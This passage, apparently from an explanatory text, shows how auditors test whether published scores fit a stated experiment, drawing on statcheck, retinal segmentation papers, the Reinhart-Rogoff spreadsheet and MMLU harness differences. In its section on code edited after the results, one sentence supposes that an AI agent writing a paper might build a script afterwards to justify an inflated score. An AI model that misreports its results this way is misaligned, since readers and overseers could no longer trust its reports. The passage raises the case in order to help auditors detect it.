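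The other 29% would have passed. An honest study always passes if the auditor has described the experiment correctly, so a pass favours correct cross-validation over this error by about 3.4 to 1 (1/0.29). This is modest evidence, and it applies only to this error.

### What a failure rules out

When a test fails, the program has searched every possible count and found none that fits, so the assumed experiment can't have produced the scores. Unlike the result of a statistical test, this conclusion doesn't depend on probability.

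But a failed test shows only that the scores could not have come from the experiment as the auditor described it, not that the researchers were dishonest. They may have removed some damaged images from the test set, made a typing error, used an unusual formula or invented the scores. Kovács and Fazekas (2023) therefore provide 17 separate test functions in *mlscorecheck* instead of one general one, to make users think about which experiment they are assuming.

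Fazekas and Kovács tried the tests on ten highly cited papers about software that classifies skin lesions. Three weren't suitable. Of the other seven, two showed no inconsistencies, three had a few that may be typing errors, and two had more serious problems.

For one of those two, Fazekas and Kovács tried other explanations, including that the authors had swapped the accuracy and specificity columns or had left out one class of lesion. None of them fitted the stated number of test images. The other paper had disclosed an uncommon formula. Its authors treated each class in turn as the positive one and averaged the results, weighted by class size. The "sensitivity" calculated this way equals

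(p × tp/p + n × tn/n) / (p + n) = (tp + tn)/(p + n),

which is just the accuracy. With this formula, the inconsistencies disappeared. Fazekas and Kovács still count the paper as inconsistent with the usual definitions. That is fair if the question is whether readers can compare its scores with those in other papers. It would be an unfair reason to suspect that someone made the scores up.

### What a pass leaves open

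A pass shows only that some set of counts would produce the scores. Those counts may not be the ones from the experiment, and the experiment may not have taken place. If someone invents 85 correct positives and 195 correct negatives and calculates the accuracy from them, that accuracy will always pass.

When a paper prints only one score for each experiment, a test without logs can rule out very little, as the constructed table shows. If the scores for dataset A are accuracies on 1,000 items, every value with one decimal is possible. The reported 72.5 ± 1.1 is also possible, because adding 0.7 to each of the five logged scores gives five possible scores with exactly that mean and the same standard deviation. The auditor needs the logs to see that the five actual runs have a mean of 71.8.

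### Which pixels count in a retinal image

The largest application of these ideas came before the general method. Researchers use software to mark which pixels in photographs of the back of the eye belong to blood vessels. For nearly two decades, they have compared their programs on a dataset called DRIVE, which has 20 fixed test images. Using the same test images should, in principle, make the published scores easy to rank.

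The camera records a round picture, the *field of view*, inside a rectangular image. The area outside the circle takes up about 30% of the pixels and contains no vessels. Some researchers score only the pixels inside the circle, while others score the whole image, which gives their software credit for labelling the black corners as non-vessel. Most papers don't say which rule they used.

The following made-up image has 100,000 pixels, of which 30,000 are outside the circle. The same software marks the same vessels in both columns:

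| | Inside the circle | All pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel pixels | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Other pixels | 61,000 | 91,000 |
| Sensitivity | 0.7500 | 0.7500 |
| Specificity | 0.9800 | 0.9866 |
| Accuracy | 0.9504 | 0.9653 |

Counting the corners raises the accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points without any improvement in the software.

The scores themselves show which rule the authors used. If w is the share of vessel pixels among all the pixels scored, then

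accuracy = w × sensitivity + (1 − w) × specificity,

and therefore

w = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − sensitivity).

The first column gives a share of 12.9% and the second 9.0%. Anyone with the image can count its vessel pixels to see which region each share belongs to.

In *A new baseline for retinal vessel segmentation*, Kovács and Fazekas (2022) applied a stricter version of this check to the 100 most cited papers in the field. They knew the number of vessel and other pixels in each test image, so they could look for whole-number counts that would produce the reported scores under each rule. They tested the averages over all 20 images and, where papers gave them, the scores for single images.

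Fazekas and Kovács later summarised the results in their paper on the general method. About 30% of the papers reported scores that fitted neither rule. The scores in the others fitted only one rule, so the test could distinguish between the two rules.

This short list is much harder to fool than a free search. Take the made-up image again, and suppose someone prints a sensitivity of 0.7500, a specificity of 0.9800 and an invented accuracy somewhere between 0.9400 and 0.9700. That range has 301 possible values with four decimals. Each rule allows at most two of them, so no more than four in 301, or 1.3%, would pass. (The calculation assumes that the accuracy is invented separately. An inventor who knew how the three scores are related could easily choose one that passes.)

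Averages over the 20 images allow a weaker test than scores for single images. The images contain different proportions of vessel pixels, so the auditor can assign good results to some and poor results to others until the averages fit. Almost all the papers gave averages, but only some gave scores for single images, so some of the papers that fitted a rule may have passed only because they reported too few scores for a stricter test.

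The choice of region also distorted the rankings. Papers that scored all pixels reported higher scores, so the rankings favoured their methods. Kovács and Fazekas found this bias in almost all the papers. They corrected the all-pixel scores to make them comparable with scores from inside the circle, and drew up a new ranking.

The remaining 30% or so of papers fit neither rule. Their authors may have drawn the circle differently, made typing errors, used another formula or invented results, and an auditor can't tell which from the scores alone. If the auditor allowed, say, a slightly larger or smaller circle for each paper, more papers would fit, but a match would no longer show much. It would be better to ask the authors for the outlines they used.

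## Letting the methods text decide: statistical checks in psychology

An auditor testing scores from retinal images has to try both pixel rules, because most authors don't state which one they used. In psychology, a program called statcheck also has two ways to recalculate a result, but it accepts the second only if certain words in the article suggest that the authors used it.

### Recomputing a p-value

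Psychologists often report a statistical test in a fixed format, such as "t(28) = 2.0, p < 0.05". The *test statistic*, here t, is the size of an effect divided by its uncertainty. The 28 is the *degrees of freedom*, which depends on the amount of data (30 people in two groups give 28). The *p-value* is the probability of a test statistic at least this far from zero if there were no real effect. Psychologists usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

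The test statistic and the degrees of freedom determine the p-value, so anyone can recalculate it without the data. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, used a program called statcheck to do this for eight journals. Statcheck converts an article to plain text, finds the results in the standard format and recalculates each p-value. It flags an inconsistency if the printed p-value doesn't match the recalculated one. The inconsistency is "gross" if it also changes whether the result is significant.

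Statcheck allows for rounding in the reported test statistic. For example, a paper might report "p < 0.05" for a t of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom. A t of exactly 2.0 gives a p-value of 0.055, but a printed 2.0 could stand for any value from 1.95 to 2.05, which gives p-values from 0.0613 down to 0.0498. Statcheck accepts the result because part of that range is below 0.05. If the paper had printed 2.00, the p-value would have to be above 0.054, and statcheck would flag the same claim.

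Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on 30,717 articles, and it found 258,105 results in 16,695 of them. Among those articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistent p-value, and 12.9% had at least one gross inconsistency. Of the p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent.

A flag doesn't show which of the three numbers is wrong. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of an author who types 1.203 instead of 12.03 for the test statistic. The p-value beside it is correct, but the program reports a gross inconsistency.

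### Words that allow a second calculation

A *two-tailed* test counts a large effect in either direction as evidence. A *one-tailed* test counts only an effect in the direction the researchers predicted, which halves the p-value if the effect goes that way. With 28 degrees of freedom, a t of 1.80 gives a two-tailed p-value of 0.083 and a one-tailed p-value of 0.041.

By default, statcheck assumes that every test is two-tailed. In the study by Nuijten and colleagues, statcheck scanned "the whole text of the article" for the words "one-tailed", "one-sided" and "directional". If it found any of them, it marked an otherwise inconsistent result as consistent if the result would have been consistent as a one-tailed test. The web version applies this rule only if the user ticks a box.

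This is a candidate list of two conventions, with a written rule that the second applies only if the article contains certain words. The program looks for those words only after finding a mismatch, but the order makes no difference because the words and the calculation are the same for every article. Nobody can add a third calculation after seeing the first two fail.

The list is also short enough that the program would reject most wrong values. For a t of 1.80, the two-tailed calculation gives 0.082 or 0.083, and the one-tailed calculation adds 0.041 and 0.042. Of the 100 three-decimal p-values from 0.001 to 0.100, the program would accept two without the rule and four with it.

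The rule is much more lenient when authors print only "p < 0.05". With 28 degrees of freedom, t must be at least 2.05 for a two-tailed test to be significant, but only 1.70 for a one-tailed test. The rule therefore excuses a false claim of significance for any t between those values if one of the words occurs in the article. Researchers have the strongest motive to make that claim about results in this range, because they just miss significance.

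### A mention of some other test

The words don't have to be near the result. Suppose that an article has 19 results, the median in the social psychology journal that Nuijten and colleagues examined, and that its authors planned one of the tests as one-tailed. A single mention of that test lets the program use either of two calculations for each of the other 18 results. Across the whole article, the program can search freely through 2¹⁹, or 524,288, combinations of conventions.

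"Directional" may not refer to a statistical test, since psychologists also study directional hearing and the directional cues that guide attention. The statcheck manual, *Extract Statistics from Articles and Recompute P-Values*, describes the keywords as strings. If the program searches for the bare string, it will also find "directional" inside "bidirectional" and inside "nondirectional", which describes a two-tailed hypothesis.

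An auditor could prevent most of this by deciding which tests each statement covers. A sentence such as "we tested the second hypothesis one-tailed" should allow the one-tailed calculation for that hypothesis only, and should also require it there. As Nuijten and colleagues describe the rule, statcheck reconsiders only results it has already found inconsistent. If authors announce a one-tailed test but print the two-tailed p-value, the result passes even though it contradicts the text.

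The same problem could arise in the imaginary paper with the constructed table. If an appendix on another experiment mentioned "the best three runs", a keyword search would allow the mean of the best three for dataset A and accept the printed 72.5. An auditor who read the sentence would see that it is not about the table.

### False alarms from silence

Authors don't always mention that a test was one-tailed. In 2016, the researchers behind statcheck were posting its reports on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. One author replied to a report, in a comment reproduced by Altmetric, saying that the p-values were correct but came from a one-tailed test. The article hadn't mentioned this, though the author thought it might be obvious from the hypotheses. The explanation is plausible, but an author who had halved a two-tailed p-value by mistake could give the same one.

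Even a test reported as one-tailed can cause a false alarm. If the effect goes against the prediction, the one-tailed p-value is large. For example, if the researchers predicted a positive effect, a t of −1.80 gives a p-value of 0.959. The manual *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do* warns that the program will flag such a result.

Corrections to p-values have caused more dispute. Researchers who run several tests may apply the Bonferroni correction by multiplying each p-value by the number of tests. Suppose researchers run three tests, and one gives t(28) = 2.47, with a p-value of 0.02. They print the corrected value, 0.06, and describe the result as not significant. The program recalculates 0.02 and reports a gross inconsistency, although the researchers followed good practice. Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, calls the program's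 inability to handle corrected p-values an important flaw.

The German psychological society, DGP (2016), took up Schmidt's criticism in a letter about the public reports. It asked for the immediate removal of any comment that turned out to be a false alarm, and argued that a public flag does damage before anyone has checked it. The *Statcheck response* (2016) pointed out that authors could reply on PubPeer, and that the developers had stated the program's shortcomings in their publications and compared its results with checks by hand.

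That comparison used 49 articles that Wicherts and two other researchers had already checked by hand. Of the 1,148 results in these articles, statcheck read 775 and flagged 56 as inconsistent. Eleven of the flags were for "p = 0.000", which the program counts as an error because a p-value can't be exactly zero, but which the manual checkers had accepted. Another 11 arose because the program didn't allow for corrections for multiple testing. Without these 22, 34 flags remain, or 4.4% of the results that the program read. The manual check found errors in 4.3%.

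Both sides can therefore be right. In this sample, corrections raised the estimated error rate by only 1.4 percentage points, which matters little to someone studying a whole field. But they also account for 11 of the 45 flags that weren't about "p = 0.000". If a quarter of such flags are false alarms, a single flag isn't enough to accuse an author.

Nuijten and colleagues at first thought that corrections were too rare to matter, because only 96 of the 30,717 articles contained the word "Bonferroni". Their own comparison should have made them doubt this, although its 11 corrected results may have come from very few articles. *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017) later found that corrections were more common than they had estimated. It also found many inconsistencies in results corrected for violations of sphericity, an assumption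 behind tests on repeated measurements. It still concluded that corrections don't explain psychology's high error rates.

The direction of the errors supports that conclusion. A correction for multiple testing raises the p-value, so it can make a significant result nonsignificant but never the reverse. Nuijten and colleagues found gross inconsistencies in 1.56% of the p-values that authors reported as significant, and in only 0.97% of the others. Such corrections can't have produced that excess. One-tailed tests that authors didn't label as one-tailed could have produced part of it, because they lower the p-value.

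The program also misses errors. It read 67.5% of the results in the 49 articles, and a later account on the LSE Impact Blog (2018) puts the share at roughly 60%. It skips most tables and any result with another number between the test statistic and the p-value. According to *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell* (2024), Schmidt used the data from the validity study to recalculate the program's sensitivity, the share of real inconsistencies it finds, and got 0.52. An article may have no flags because the program couldn't read its results.

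If "Bonferroni" were added to the list of keywords, the auditor would also need to find the number of tests in the article and allow only that multiplier. A one-tailed test always halves the p-value, but a correction could multiply it by any number of tests. If the uncorrected value is 0.02 and the auditor accepts any multiplier from one to ten, then 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on up to 0.20 all become acceptable, which is half of the two-decimal values from 0.01 to 0.20.

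### Going back to the raw data

A p-value can agree with a test statistic that someone calculated wrongly or invented. To check the statistic itself, an auditor has to repeat the analysis on the data. In *The Reproducibility of Statistical Results in Psychological Research*, Artner, Verliefde and colleagues (2020) did this for 46 articles published in 2012, using raw data that the articles' authors had provided.

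They identified 232 key statistical claims and tried to reproduce the test statistic, degrees of freedom and p-value for each by closely following the article's method section. They succeeded for 163 claims (70%), but 18 of these required departing from the analysis that the article described.

| Outcome | Claims | Share of 232 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced by following the description | 145 | 62.5% |
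| Reproduced only by departing from it | 18 | 7.8% |
| Not reproduced | 69 | 29.7% |

Artner and colleagues include the 18 among their successes but also report them separately. The 18 can count as reproducible under the definition in a summary of Artner's later thesis, published by the graduate school IOPS, which requires that independent researchers can verify a result by identifying the underlying calculation and carrying it out on the same data. The article identified the calculation for each of the 145 claims, but for the 18, the main evidence that the researchers had found the right calculation was that its result matched the reported one.

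The successful reproductions often took what Artner and colleagues call "trial-and-error work". Researchers who have the data but not the original analysis script must rebuild the analysis from a description that often has gaps. FORRT's *Planning and Conducting Reproductions and Replications* recommends special attention to how the original researchers excluded outliers, transformed variables and handled missing data, because many articles describe these steps incompletely.

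Many different conventions could explain each of these gaps. Suppose a data file contains 62 people in two groups, and the article reports a t test with 58 degrees of freedom. An ordinary t test on all 62 would have 60, so the authors probably left out two people. There are 1,891 possible pairs, and an auditor who tried them all could probably reproduce most values of t near the one for the full data, much as the subsets of five seeds reproduced most values for dataset A.

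Suppose the method section contains a rule, such as leaving out anyone whose average response time is more than three standard deviations from the group's mean. The auditor can apply the rule before looking at t. If it removes two people, the degrees of freedom support the description, and the auditor has only one value of t to compare. If it removes five, the auditor knows before comparing t that the description is wrong or incomplete.

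### What the 18 matches are worth

As the likelihood ratios for the constructed table showed, a match found by trial is weaker evidence the more analyses the researchers were prepared to try. The description failed for 87 claims, the 18 and the 69 together. Suppose, purely for illustration, that all 87 printed test statistics were wrong, that each could have taken any of 300 values, and that the researchers tried ten alternative analyses for each claim. They would then expect about

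87 × 10/300 = 2.9

accidental matches. If the wrong values were all close to the right ones, so that each could have taken only 50 values, the expected number would rise to 17.4, almost as many as the 18 matches reported.

These figures are probably too pessimistic about the real study, because most of the claims were probably honest and an alternative analysis also had to reproduce the degrees of freedom. (The p-value adds almost nothing, because it follows from the other two numbers.) But the calculation shows why a reader needs the 18 as a separate figure. The share of claims with a correct description is 62.5%, while 70% is the share for which the researchers found some analysis that worked.

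The separate count also records that the articles' descriptions of their methods are wrong or incomplete. Even if all 18 numbers are correct, a reader who followed those descriptions would get different ones. The mistake may be only a missing sentence about outliers, but it can also change the meaning of a result. If an article describes a comparison that adjusts for age, and only an unadjusted comparison reproduces its number, the article is making a false claim about a real number.

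Artner and colleagues also found that 13 of the 185 claims reported as significant were no longer significant after recalculation. An auditor who kept trying analyses until each of these became significant again would have hidden the most consequential errors in the study.

### When the text is silent or wrong

When a paper doesn't state a convention, the auditor needs a default and can choose it by counting how often authors use each one. Nuijten and colleagues did this for results printed as "p = 0.05", which could be on either side of the significance threshold. They read 236 such results in context and found that authors had treated 94.3% as significant, so they set the program to do the same. The default will be wrong about one time in 18, but the auditor can report that error rate with the results.

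An auditor who finds a mismatch with a default should ask the authors about it rather than accuse them. Their answer is more convincing if it comes with something that predates the question, such as an analysis plan or the original script. If the authors don't reply, working files can serve the same purpose. The auditor should also check the answer against every result it covers. If an author explains that a study used one-tailed tests throughout, the other p-values in that study should be one-tailed too.

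If the text states a convention and the numbers don't fit it, the auditor should record that failure before trying any other convention. If another convention later fits, the auditor should record the match in a separate column, along with the number of conventions tried. The match can explain how the error might have happened, but the original check still counts as failed.

Part of the constructed table contradicts the methods text whether that text reads "mean over five seeds" or "mean of the best three runs". With the first wording, A remains a mismatch, even though the best three runs average to the printed value. With the second, A matches, but B and C should be 64.2 and 80.6, not the printed 63.7 and 80.1.

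## Letting the working files decide: a debt spreadsheet and a language-model benchmark

When the methods text omits or misstates how a number was calculated, an auditor can turn to the files used for the calculation. A spreadsheet formula or a line in a script usually specifies a convention more exactly than a sentence in the paper, because a computer had to carry it out. The best-known example comes from economics.

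In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compared economic growth at different levels of public debt. They sorted annual records of 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009 into four categories by the ratio of debt to gross domestic product (GDP), a country's yearly output. Growth averaged between 2.8% and 4.1% in the three lower categories, but −0.1% where debt exceeded 90% of GDP. Politicians who favoured spending cuts often cited the paper.

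Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, tried to reproduce the −0.1%. Reinhart and Rogoff had put their country data online but hadn't specified the exact series, years and methods they used, and the public data didn't give the published averages. According to the 2013 working-paper version, Herndon, Ash and Pollin's first attempts came out close to the figures they later presented as correct. They could explain the −0.1% only after Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the working spreadsheet.

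### What the spreadsheet contained

Herndon and colleagues found four differences between the spreadsheet's calculation and a plain average over all the available years:

- The formula averaged rows 30 to 44 of a list that ran to row 49. This left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.
- The calculation excluded the years 1946–50 for Australia and Canada and 1946–49 for New Zealand. All 14 of these records belong in the highest debt category.
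- The spreadsheet averaged each country's years first and then averaged the countries, giving each one equal weight.
- New Zealand's average changed from −7.6% to −7.9% when someone copied it from one sheet to another.

The highest category should have contained 110 country-years (one country in one year). The exclusions reduced this to 96, and the wrong row range reduced it further to 71. In their August 2010 follow-up on VoxEU, *Debt and growth revisited*, Reinhart and Rogoff gave the number as 96 and listed all 20 countries as included. So they apparently knew about the exclusions but not about the missing rows.

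### One year in New Zealand

The United Kingdom spent 19 years in the highest category, with average growth of 2.4%. After the exclusions, New Zealand had only one year there, 1951, with growth of −7.6%. If these were the only two countries, the two ways of averaging would give

mean of the country averages: (2.4 − 7.6) / 2 = −2.6%

mean of the country-years: (19 × 2.4 − 7.6) / 20 = 1.9%.

This is the same choice as the one between the mean of scores and the score of means for classifiers. The published calculation gave each of the seven countries remaining in the highest category an equal weight of 14.3%, so New Zealand's one year, 1951, counted as much as the United Kingdom's 19. A plain average of all 110 country-years would give the United Kingdom a weight of 17.3% and New Zealand 0.9%.

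Equal weighting makes a large difference only when a single extreme year represents a whole country. New Zealand's growth in the four excluded years was 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9% and 10.8%. With those years restored, its average is 2.6%, and the two methods give 2.5% and 2.4% for the pair of countries.

### From 2.2% to −0.1%

The table below adds the four differences one at a time, using the results Herndon and colleagues calculated for each combination. All figures are average annual growth in per cent.

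| Calculation | Debt below 30% | 30–60% | 60–90% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, equal weight per country-year | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Equal weight per country | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Also without the 14 excluded years | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Also without the five missing rows | 4.1 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| Also with the copying error | 4.1 | 2.9 | 3.4 | −0.1 |
| Published bar chart, approximate | 3.8 or 4.1 | 2.9 | 3.4 | −0.1 |
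| Published appendix table | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | −0.1 |

A reader can check the last step by hand. The seven remaining country averages are 2.9, 2.4, 1.0, 0.7, −7.9, 2.4 and −2.0. They add up to −0.5, and dividing by seven gives −0.07, which rounds to −0.1.

The same steps reproduce the bar chart in the three higher categories. They may also reproduce the lowest one, where the working paper puts the bar at 4.1% and the journal version puts it at 3.8%. The published appendix table doesn't agree with the published chart. Its 2.8% for the 30–60% category may be due to rounding, since the country averages give about 2.85%, but its 2.8% for the 60–90% category is far from the recalculated 3.4%.

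An auditor could easily close that gap by leaving out two countries. The row error leaves 14 countries in the 60–90% category, including Norway, which grew 10.2% in its only year there. Leaving out Norway and any one of Ireland, New Zealand or Spain gives an average of 2.8%. There is even a plausible reason to drop Norway and Spain, since they are the only two countries with a single year in the category. But applying that rule to the whole table would also remove New Zealand from the highest category, making the average there 1.2% instead of −0.1%.

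It is better to record the 2.8% as unexplained. In *Errata*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) report that their own spreadsheet does give 2.8% for this category, even with the row error. They also say they cleaned up the file and found a few blank cells that could disturb the formulas. The two groups must have calculated something differently, but neither explains what.

### Why the explanation is convincing

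There are other ways to get −0.1%. With the correct figures for every country, the average for Italy, Japan and the United States is

(1.0 + 0.7 − 2.0) / 3 = −0.1%.

Ten countries appear in the highest category, so an auditor could average 1,023 different groups of them, and a match with one would mean very little. This particular group also doesn't match the published figures in the other categories. For debt of 60–90%, its average is 2.0%, which matches neither the chart nor the appendix table.

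Herndon and colleagues took their steps from the spreadsheet rather than choosing them to reproduce the published result. The formula already stopped at row 44, and the excluded years were already missing from the calculation. If the published figure had been 1.5%, they would have found the same four differences and would have had to report that these didn't explain it. In the terms used for the constructed table, the spreadsheet gave them their only candidate convention.

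The row error also turned up in other results. Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the error in one figure in an early reply, *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, but held that their table of results since 1800 didn't have the same problems. In errata published a few weeks later, they reported the error in both sets of results. The formula for the longer period stopped at row 19 of a list that ended at row 24.

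The spreadsheet showed that the −0.1% came from a real calculation, so nobody fabricated it, but the calculation accidentally left out Belgium's 25 years of high debt. In the errata, Reinhart and Rogoff kept equal weights, restored the missing rows and added back New Zealand's 1948 and 1949. Average growth at high debt became 1.0% with their original source for New Zealand, and 2.0% with another historical series.

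### The dispute over weighting

Reinhart and Rogoff never accepted that equal weighting was a mistake. In the same early reply, they called the method natural because they didn't want to overweight Greece, which had debt above 90% for 19 years. A later reply, *Reinhart and Rogoff: Responding to Our Critics* (2013), quotes the econometrician James Hamilton, who saw no deep flaw in their method and no obvious advantage in the alternative. Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, adds that equal weighting limits the influence of errors and peculiarities in any one country and reduces the effect of serial correlation, the tendency of neighbouring years to resemble each other.

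Herndon and colleagues concede that 19 years in one country may not deserve 19 times the weight of a single year, because of serial correlation. They object that the 2010 paper never justified weighting the two equally. Reinhart and Rogoff reply that their method was clear from a table of individual country averages. An auditor can leave the economic argument open and record equal weighting as a legitimate convention that the paper didn't spell out. The worry about Greece looks exaggerated. In the full data, with ten countries in the highest category, weighting by country-year would raise Greece's share from 10% to 17.3%, the same as the United Kingdom's and less than Belgium's 22.7%.

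Rogoff also argues that weighting accounts for most of the difference between the two results, but its share depends on the order of the steps. Changing the weights first lowers the average by 0.3 points, from 2.2% to 1.9%. Changing them after the exclusions and the row error lowers it by 1.7 points, from 1.7% to 0.0%. Because the effects interact, weighting has no fixed share of the gap, and an auditor should publish the results for the combinations of changes, as Herndon and colleagues did.

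The critics called the exclusion of years "selective". Reinhart and Rogoff had kept the United States' four years of high debt after the war, when its economy mostly shrank, but left out years in which the three affected countries mostly grew. They denied any intent to skew the result, and the spreadsheet can't settle the question because it shows only which years they excluded. They said they had only just added some of the data, including New Zealand's, and hadn't yet checked its quality. They had also left out Spain from 1959 to 1980, when it had low debt and average growth of 6.1%, and including those years would have strengthened their result.

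### One benchmark, three programs

A similar puzzle arose in 2023, when Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, than in Meta's own paper. The test was MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs that run this test: the original from the University of California, Berkeley; Stanford's HELM; and the one the leaderboard used, the Harness from the research group EleutherAI.

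All three programs show the model five solved examples before each question, but their prompts differ slightly. The Harness, for instance, omits the line that names the subject. The programs differ more in how they determine the model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. The original program compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and ignores all other tokens. HELM has the model generate an answer and marks it correct only if it is the right letter. The January 2023 version of the Harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both the letter and the text after it.

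Suppose the correct answer is A, and the model gives a probability of 0.3 to A, 0.2 to B and 0.4 to an irrelevant word. The original program marks the model right, because A is the most probable letter. HELM marks it wrong, because the model would produce the irrelevant word. The Harness multiplies the probability of each letter by the probabilities of the tokens in its text. If A's text has ten tokens and B's has five, each with a probability of 0.5, the results are

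A: 0.3 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.0003

B: 0.2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.006.

The Harness therefore chooses B and marks the model wrong. It can also be set to divide the logarithm of each result by the number of tokens, so that longer answers aren't at a disadvantage. With that setting, A scores −0.74 and B scores −0.85, so the model is marked right again.

Hugging Face ran eight models through all three programs. The scores are the share of questions that each program marked correct:

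| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.584 | 0.583 | 0.457 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.470 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| RedPajama-7B | 0.269 | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 0.262 | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

No single correction converts one program's scores into another's. Compared with the original program, the Harness scores LLaMA-65B 14.8 points lower and Falcon-7B 9.6 points higher. Falcon-40B ranks first under the Harness, while LLaMA-65B ranks first under the other two programs.

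Hugging Face gives the published score of LLaMA-65B as 0.637, which HELM reproduces exactly. The original program's score differs by 0.001. The LLaMA team had adapted the original program, so an auditor who chose HELM because its score was closest would have been wrong. The team's changes could easily account for a difference of 0.001, and knowing which program they started from is much better evidence than a slightly closer score.

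For the three larger LLaMA models, scores from the original program and HELM differ by only 0.001. For the 7B model they are 0.351 and 0.339, so its published score would be a more useful test. Hugging Face compares its results only with the published score for the 65B model, which rules out the Harness as the source of that score but doesn't establish that the original program produced the published scores for the whole family.

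A benchmark score can depend on both the program that produced it and the program's version. In a forum thread, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user reported that the leaderboard was running an old version of the Harness with a fault in how it split text into tokens. The user estimated that a later version would raise the scores of LLaMA-based models by about five points on average.

### What changed after 2023

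While Hugging Face was preparing its explanation, volunteers changed the Harness to score MMLU the way the original program did, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models. It also published the exact code versions behind its comparison so others could repeat it.

Even after agreement on one program, model developers continued to report MMLU scores obtained with unusual prompts. In response, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reported results from simple, standardised prompts. The Stanford group also published the accuracy for each of the 57 subjects and every raw prompt and prediction, so an auditor can re-score the answers under any rule instead of guessing which rule produced the total. Scoring rules still vary in newer tests, as Masters and colleagues found in 2026 when they re-scored entries to data-science competitions.

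Published rules help only if people apply them in the same way. Hugging Face's second leaderboard rescaled each model's scores between a lower and an upper bound. In *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a user who tried to follow the leaderboard's rules for Llama-2-7b reproduced only two of six columns. For MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the user got 18.61 and the leaderboard showed 9.57.

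Arithmetic suggests an explanation for that column. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten possible answers, so guessing should score about 10%. If 18.61 is the score before rescaling and 10 is the lower bound, the rescaled score is

100 × (18.61 − 10) / (100 − 10) = 9.57.

The user probably forgot to rescale the result. This explanation came after the mismatch was found, but an auditor can check the lower bound it relies on in the leaderboard's rules. Rescaling doesn't explain the gap on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where the user got 18.48 and the leaderboard showed 25.19. IFEval's lower bound is zero, so rescaling leaves the score unchanged. Two other columns differ by less than half a point, and those differences are also unexplained.

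### Ranking the evidence from files

Files differ in how many of the choices in a convention they settle. The strongest evidence comes first in this table:

| Evidence | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A script that writes the table from the logs | Every choice | Whether someone edited the output by hand |
| An evaluation program at a known version | How to score each answer or run | Which runs to include and how to average them |
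| A value in a configuration file | One setting | Whether another instruction overrode it |
| A default setting | One setting, if nobody changed it | Whether anybody changed it |

The 1,920 conventions counted near the beginning give a rough idea of how far each kind of file narrows the possibilities. A script leaves only one. An evaluation program that fixes the treatment of failed runs, the data split and the weighting leaves 240. A configuration value that fixes the checkpoint rule leaves 480. A default for that rule also leaves 480, but only if the authors didn't override it, so a cautious auditor keeps the other 1,440 in mind.

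An auditor needs to know a program's version as well as its name. The name "Harness" covers two ways of scoring MMLU, so an auditor who downloads the latest version may use the wrong one. Defaults can also change between versions, so the auditor should look them up in the version the authors used.

Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet belongs near the top of the ranking because its formulas calculated the published averages. It ranks below a script because people can type over cells and copy values by hand, which is how −7.6 became −7.9. Herndon and colleagues concluded that economists should prefer reproducible code to working spreadsheets. A small error in their own working paper illustrates the point. The text says 71 country-years remain, but a table shows 75 because it counts five years for New Zealand instead of one. The journal version has 71 in both places.

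Even a script needs reading, because it may print hard-coded results instead of calculating every cell from the logged scores.

### Code edited after the results

This evidence depends on the files being the ones that produced the numbers, and honest people often change files. The volunteers who improved the Harness made its current version useless for checking the leaderboard's first scores, and Reinhart and Rogoff cleaned up their spreadsheet before they published the errata. An auditor needs the version the authors used to make the table. The easiest way to provide it is to have each run log its exact code version and a copy of its configuration.

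Deliberate edits are harder to detect. Suppose the researchers who reported the constructed table, or an AI agent that wrote the paper, need to defend the 72.5 for dataset A. They can write a script that averages the best three runs for A and all five for B and C. The script reproduces all three means from the real logs, so it looks like the strongest kind of evidence. But choosing a separate rule for each row is a free search, even when the rules are written as a program. If they wrote the script to fit the table, the match is no better evidence than if an auditor had found those rules by trial.

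The auditor should therefore ask when the script was written and why it treats A differently. A version history helps, but authors can change the dates in a history they control. A copy that someone else received before the question arose is better evidence, as are tamper-evident records.

A file's contents can also make it more or less credible. Someone who edited a spreadsheet to defend the −0.1% would be very unlikely to add a formula that mistakenly skipped five countries. A script that averages only the best three of five runs for dataset A deserves more suspicion, because dropping the two worst makes the result look better.

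## One mistake that explains a whole gene list, and the genes it leaves over

Herndon and colleagues had the spreadsheet that produced the disputed average. Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, researchers at the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, had to work out a calculation mostly from its published results, which doctors were already using to choose drugs for cancer patients. They call this kind of work "forensic bioinformatics" in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009).

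### Choosing a drug by gene activity

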